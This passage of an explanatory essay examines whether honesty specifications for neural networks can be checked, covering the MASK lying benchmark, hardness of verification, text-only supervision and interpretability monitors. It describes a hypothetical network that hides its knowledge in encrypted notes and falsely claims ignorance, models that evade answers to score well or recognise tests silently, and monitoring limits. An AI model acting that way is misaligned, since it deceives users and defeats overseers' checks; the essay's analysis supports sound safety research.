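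In terms of algorithmic knowledge, MASK uses the model's own answers as its knowledge algorithm. The test is not trivial because MASK collects those answers under different conditions from the statement it is testing. This works as long as the model stops lying when it is no longer under pressure. If a model gives the same false answer to every prompt, MASK classifies it as sincerely mistaken. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post about the benchmark's results, raises the related worry that capable models may recognise fictional scenarios and pretend to be honest in them.

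One group of examples in the benchmark uses a different notion of belief. The prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has no neutral questions for these examples because the facts are already in the prompt. This treats the model as knowing what it has been told, much as *K* does. That is fairly safe when the prompt states the fact outright, but it would fail if the model had to derive the fact from a long document.

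MASK tests only the ban on lying. It would not count "I don't know" as a lie in any of the four cases, even after the network had opened the message and moved the deliveries. A researcher could extend it by also asking neutral questions about the message and comparing the answers. This would detect a network that admits knowing the content when nothing is at stake, but not one that always denies knowing it. For the puzzle, the result would depend on how much reasoning the neutral prompt allowed.

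Newer models score much better. *Smarter models lie less* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet avoided lying in 95% of examples when it used written reasoning and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model can score higher without telling the truth more often. *Smarter models lie less* objects that the published ranking uses the share of examples without a lie, which also rises when models become more evasive or less consistent. In the forum discussion, the researcher defended this choice by arguing that a model that always evades has told no lies of commission. By this measure, a network that answered "I don't know" to every pressure prompt would get a perfect score.

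## Can such a specification be checked on a real network?

A benchmark such as MASK tests a network's replies to a sample of prompts, whereas an honesty specification requires the network to follow a rule on every input. How hard this is to check depends partly on which notion of knowledge the rule uses.

If an engineer can list every point of a system, a program can check *K* by evaluating the sentence at each point where the agent has its current local state. This takes time polynomial in the number of points and the length of the sentence.

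Nobody has such a list for a large neural network. The engineer has only the network, and each possible input adds at least one point to the list. A network that takes *d* bits has 2^*d* possible inputs. For *d* = 20 that is 1,048,576, so a computer that tests 1,000 inputs a second finishes in under 18 minutes. For *d* = 1,000, enough to store a sentence of about 125 characters, there are about 10³⁰¹ inputs, and a billion computers that each tested a billion inputs a second would need more than 10²⁷⁵ years.

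### Looking for a counterexample

The engineer might hope to avoid testing every input. A network in a given local state fails to know *φ* exactly when some possible input leads to that state while *φ* is false. Researchers who verify neural networks call this kind of problem reachability. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as deciding whether any input that meets one set of conditions produces an output that meets another.

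A small construction shows why the search is hard. It uses ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Take a logical formula made of clauses, such as "*a* or *b*", and let each variable be a binary input. For each clause, one unit computes

ReLU(1 − number of true literals in the clause),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network subtracts the sum of these values from the number of clauses, so its output is the number of true clauses. Now add one more input, a switch, that makes every clause true when it is on.

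If the local state is just the output and all the clauses are true, the network knows that the switch is on exactly when no assignment of the variables makes every clause true with the switch off. The clauses "*a* or *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *b*" cannot all be true with the switch off, so an output of 3 guarantees that the switch is on. Without the last clause, setting *b* to 1 makes both remaining clauses true, so an output of 2 does not determine the switch's position. A polynomial-time method for checking *K* in all such networks would therefore determine whether any given formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment, which would imply P = NP.

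*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for inputs that can be any real numbers in a region. Verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a polynomial-time method would again imply P = NP.

The difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLU units are active. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that once someone has guessed this for every unit, a computer can solve the remaining linear program in polynomial time. But *k* units allow up to 2^*k* guesses. Real computers also round numbers to a fixed number of bits. For networks that compute this way, checking a specification about the bits is PSPACE-hard, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

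The engineer can make *K* easy to check by treating all of the network's activity as its local state, because the activity almost always determines the input. But *K* then holds for every fact about the input, which brings back the problem of omniscience.

### What verification tools handle

Hardness results concern the worst case, and many particular networks are easier. Verification tools usually calculate bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs instead of testing inputs one by one. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*). An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU unit's value is at most 1, so bounding the units separately shows only that the output is at most 2. The tool therefore splits the problem into the cases *x* ≥ *y* and *x* < *y*. In each case one of the units is 0,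 so the output is at most 1. This method, called branch and bound, can double the number of cases with every split.

Tool developers compare their programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and networks of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
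|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Tools attempt networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time on many of the tasks. The 2025 competition also included VGGNet16, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

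A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as VGGNet16 and over 90,000 times as large as the biggest transformer in the ViT benchmark. The language model is also a transformer, and transformers are so hard to verify that the benchmark uses only models with two or three layers.

Most of the properties in the competition are local. A typical one is that no small change to a particular image alters the network's classification. In the ViT benchmark, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. A small change to a sentence is harder to define, since adding "not" can reverse its meaning.

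Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly.

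An honesty specification also has to be written as conditions on inputs and outputs. One way to do this would be to attach a probe for *φ* to the network as an extra output. A benchmark about power grids similarly builds the calculation of rule violations into the network, because the competition's file format could not express it. A tool could then search for an input on which the probe detects *φ* but the network denies it, or prove that there is none. Such a proof would not show whether the probe correctly reads what the network knows.

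### The cost of algorithmic knowledge

Checking *X* at a single point takes much less computation. The engineer runs the knowledge algorithm once on the sentence and the local data and checks whether it returns "Yes". Halpern and colleagues point out that the amount of computation this takes has essentially nothing to do with how hard it is to decide whether a sentence is valid.

A "Yes" by itself shows only what the algorithm answered. If the specification relies on the algorithm being sound, the engineer has to compare its answers with *K* wherever the agent uses it. The table shows the cost for one sentence about the input if the engineer tests inputs one by one:

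| Question | What the engineer does | Work with *d* binary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is *Xφ* true at this point? | runs the algorithm | 1 run |
| Is *Kφ* true at this point? | finds every input that leads to the same local state and evaluates *φ* there | up to 2^*d* inputs |
| Is the algorithm sound for *φ*? | compares its answer with *K* at every point | up to 2^*d* runs, plus the check of *K* |

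A wrong "Yes" is easier to demonstrate than a wrong "No", because the engineer needs to find only one point with the same local state where *φ* is false. To show that a "No" is wrong, the engineer must establish that *φ* is true at every such point.

The engineer can make the check finite and manageable by restricting it to chosen sentences and data, as Halpern and colleagues allow for both soundness and completeness. With 50 sentences and 10,000 prompts, the check takes 500,000 runs, or about 14 hours at a tenth of a second each. The engineer also needs to know the right answers, so each prompt should clearly settle each sentence or clearly leave it open.

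The result then doesn't prove anything about other prompts. If the 10,000 prompts are a random sample of real use and the algorithm makes no mistakes on a given sentence, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate for that sentence is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a system that answers a million such questions a day would still give about 300 wrong answers daily. The sample would also almost certainly miss a fault that appears only after a rare phrase, which an attacker could type on purpose.

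### Agents whose rules are on a list

Limits on time and memory are easier to verify when agents reason with explicit rules. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues analyze such agents with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. It determines whether the agents can achieve a goal within given limits on steps, memory and messages.

As an example, let one computer in the vaccine store hold "the room was above freezing" and "if the room was above freezing, the vaccine is useless". A second computer holds "if the vaccine is useless, the clinic must be cancelled". In each step, a computer can either draw one conclusion or copy one sentence from the other. A model checker would find that the second computer can conclude that the clinic must be cancelled after three steps and one message:

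1. The first computer concludes that the vaccine is useless.
2. The second computer copies this sentence.
3. The second computer concludes that the clinic must be cancelled.

It would also find that two steps are not enough, and that no amount of time is enough without messages. This question is about one given system, whereas Pucella studied whether there is any system that satisfies a specification.

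The method needs a list of sentences and rules, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of memory cells and possible sentences. An agent with two memory cells and ten possible sentences has at most 121 memory states, because each cell can hold one of the sentences or be empty. With ten cells and 1,000 sentences, the maximum is about 10³⁰.

The limits are simple to check for a neural network. Its design fixes how many operations it performs for each word, and an engineer can cap the number of words it writes before it answers. But the list of rules is missing, because nobody wrote the network's knowledge down as sentences.

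### When the network can compute more than its checker

So far the checker has lacked time, but it may also lack information that the network has. Suppose the network that schedules deliveries saves notes encrypted with a 128-bit key that only it holds. It records that the warehouse will close, moves the deliveries, and tells a user that it doesn't know about any closure. A monitor can read the encrypted notes and the replies, but not the key.

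There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a monitor that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If the note is several sentences of ordinary English, almost certainly only one key turns the encrypted text into sensible English. The monitor then has enough information to determine what the note says, but no feasible way to work it out.

The monitor can still check some claims about knowledge. If the network outputs a claim to know what the note contains, it can also output the key, and the monitor can decrypt the note. Similarly, anyone who claims to know the factors of a 617-digit number can prove it with one multiplication. But no message from the network could prove that it has no key. A weaker checker can therefore confirm "I know" much more easily than "I don't know", and the rule against false ignorance depends on checking claims of "I don't know".

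An engineer who controls a copy of the network can test whether it uses the information in its encrypted notes without having the key. The engineer gives the copy a message about a closure one day and a message about normal opening hours the next, saves both encrypted notes, and then swaps them to see whether the deliveries change. A simpler precaution is to forbid notes that the monitor cannot read.

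### Supervisors who see only text

Most people who use a language model see only its text. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that supervisors who see only the text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. They prove two theorems under stated assumptions.

The first concerns questions such as what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it does not. Mason and Anand call a system honest if, for some small number *ε*, it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − *ε* in the first world and abstains with probability at least 1 − *ε* in the second. They assume that the reply depends only on the question, so the probabilities are the same in both worlds. The probabilities of answering correctly and abstaining would then have to add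 up to at least 2(1 − *ε*), which is more than 1 if *ε* is below one half, so no system can meet both requirements.

The same reasoning makes *K* useful for impossibility results. The weak assumption is that the network is the same in both worlds, because a network's weights depend on its training text, which might well mention the study if it existed. The definition also requires more than not lying, since a system that always answers "I don't know" fails it in the first world, even if that answer is true.

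The second theorem allows the system to consult documents and adds a supervisor who trains it but can afford only a limited amount of checking. Suppose checking an invented answer costs too much in either world:

1. The supervisor sees the same question and the same answer in both worlds, with no result from a check.
2. The supervisor therefore gives the same reward in both.
3. Training changes the network in the same way in both, on the assumption that the change depends only on what the supervisor observes and the reward.
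4. The network therefore gets no signal that would teach it to answer in one world and abstain in the other.

Mason and Anand verified the argument up to the third step with the proof checker Lean, and argue for the last step informally. The assumption in the third step is strong because, in practice, a training update also depends on the documents the network has read, which may differ between the worlds. A network might also learn to abstain on questions the supervisor can check, and carry that habit over to other questions. The theorem shows that feedback on unchecked answers cannot guarantee honesty, but it leaves open whether a network trained this way can be honest. Mason and Anand limit their result to supervision during use, and exclude training examples that people have had time to check.

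They add that more judges do not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. This result does not cover a judge who looks up a source or can ask further questions. The verifier in the square-root protocol, for example, sees only messages but can expose an impostor because it chooses the challenges.

The experiments used 200 questions and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had no answer because they concerned things such as invented people or future events. Mason and Anand report that the models' stated confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36 for accuracy, so the models usually claimed more confidence when they were wrong. Stated confidence was still informative, because reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, provided that the pattern held on new questions and after further training.

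They obtained an AUC of 0.757 from token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words or parts of words. They then used different signals to choose which answers to check, and replaced any inventions they found with a refusal. The table shows the share of acceptable responses afterwards:

| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, plus looking up citations |
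|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Entropy does modestly but consistently better than length. The comparison puts length at some disadvantage, because Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers within each category.

The 0.757 figure measures how well entropy separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so it doesn't show that entropy detects lies. Models also wrote invented references with more certainty than real ones, which makes entropy misleading for citations. An honest "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident correct answer, so the signal may become less useful as models learn to refuse. Mason and Anand leave open whether someone could train a model to produce misleading entropy.

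### Reading internal activity

Developers can examine far more than entropy. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. A full account of a network's mechanisms would be a natural basis for proving that the network meets an honesty specification, but producing such an account is no longer either team's main aim.

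One reason for the change at Anthropic is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes one kind, natural language autoencoders. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these autoencoders revealed that the model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that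 many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits.

Probes are also in regular use for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a first check that takes little compute. Developers can write thousands of jailbreak attempts and measure how many a probe catches. They have no comparable collection of lies that a model told for its own reasons, so they cannot yet test an honesty probe the same way.
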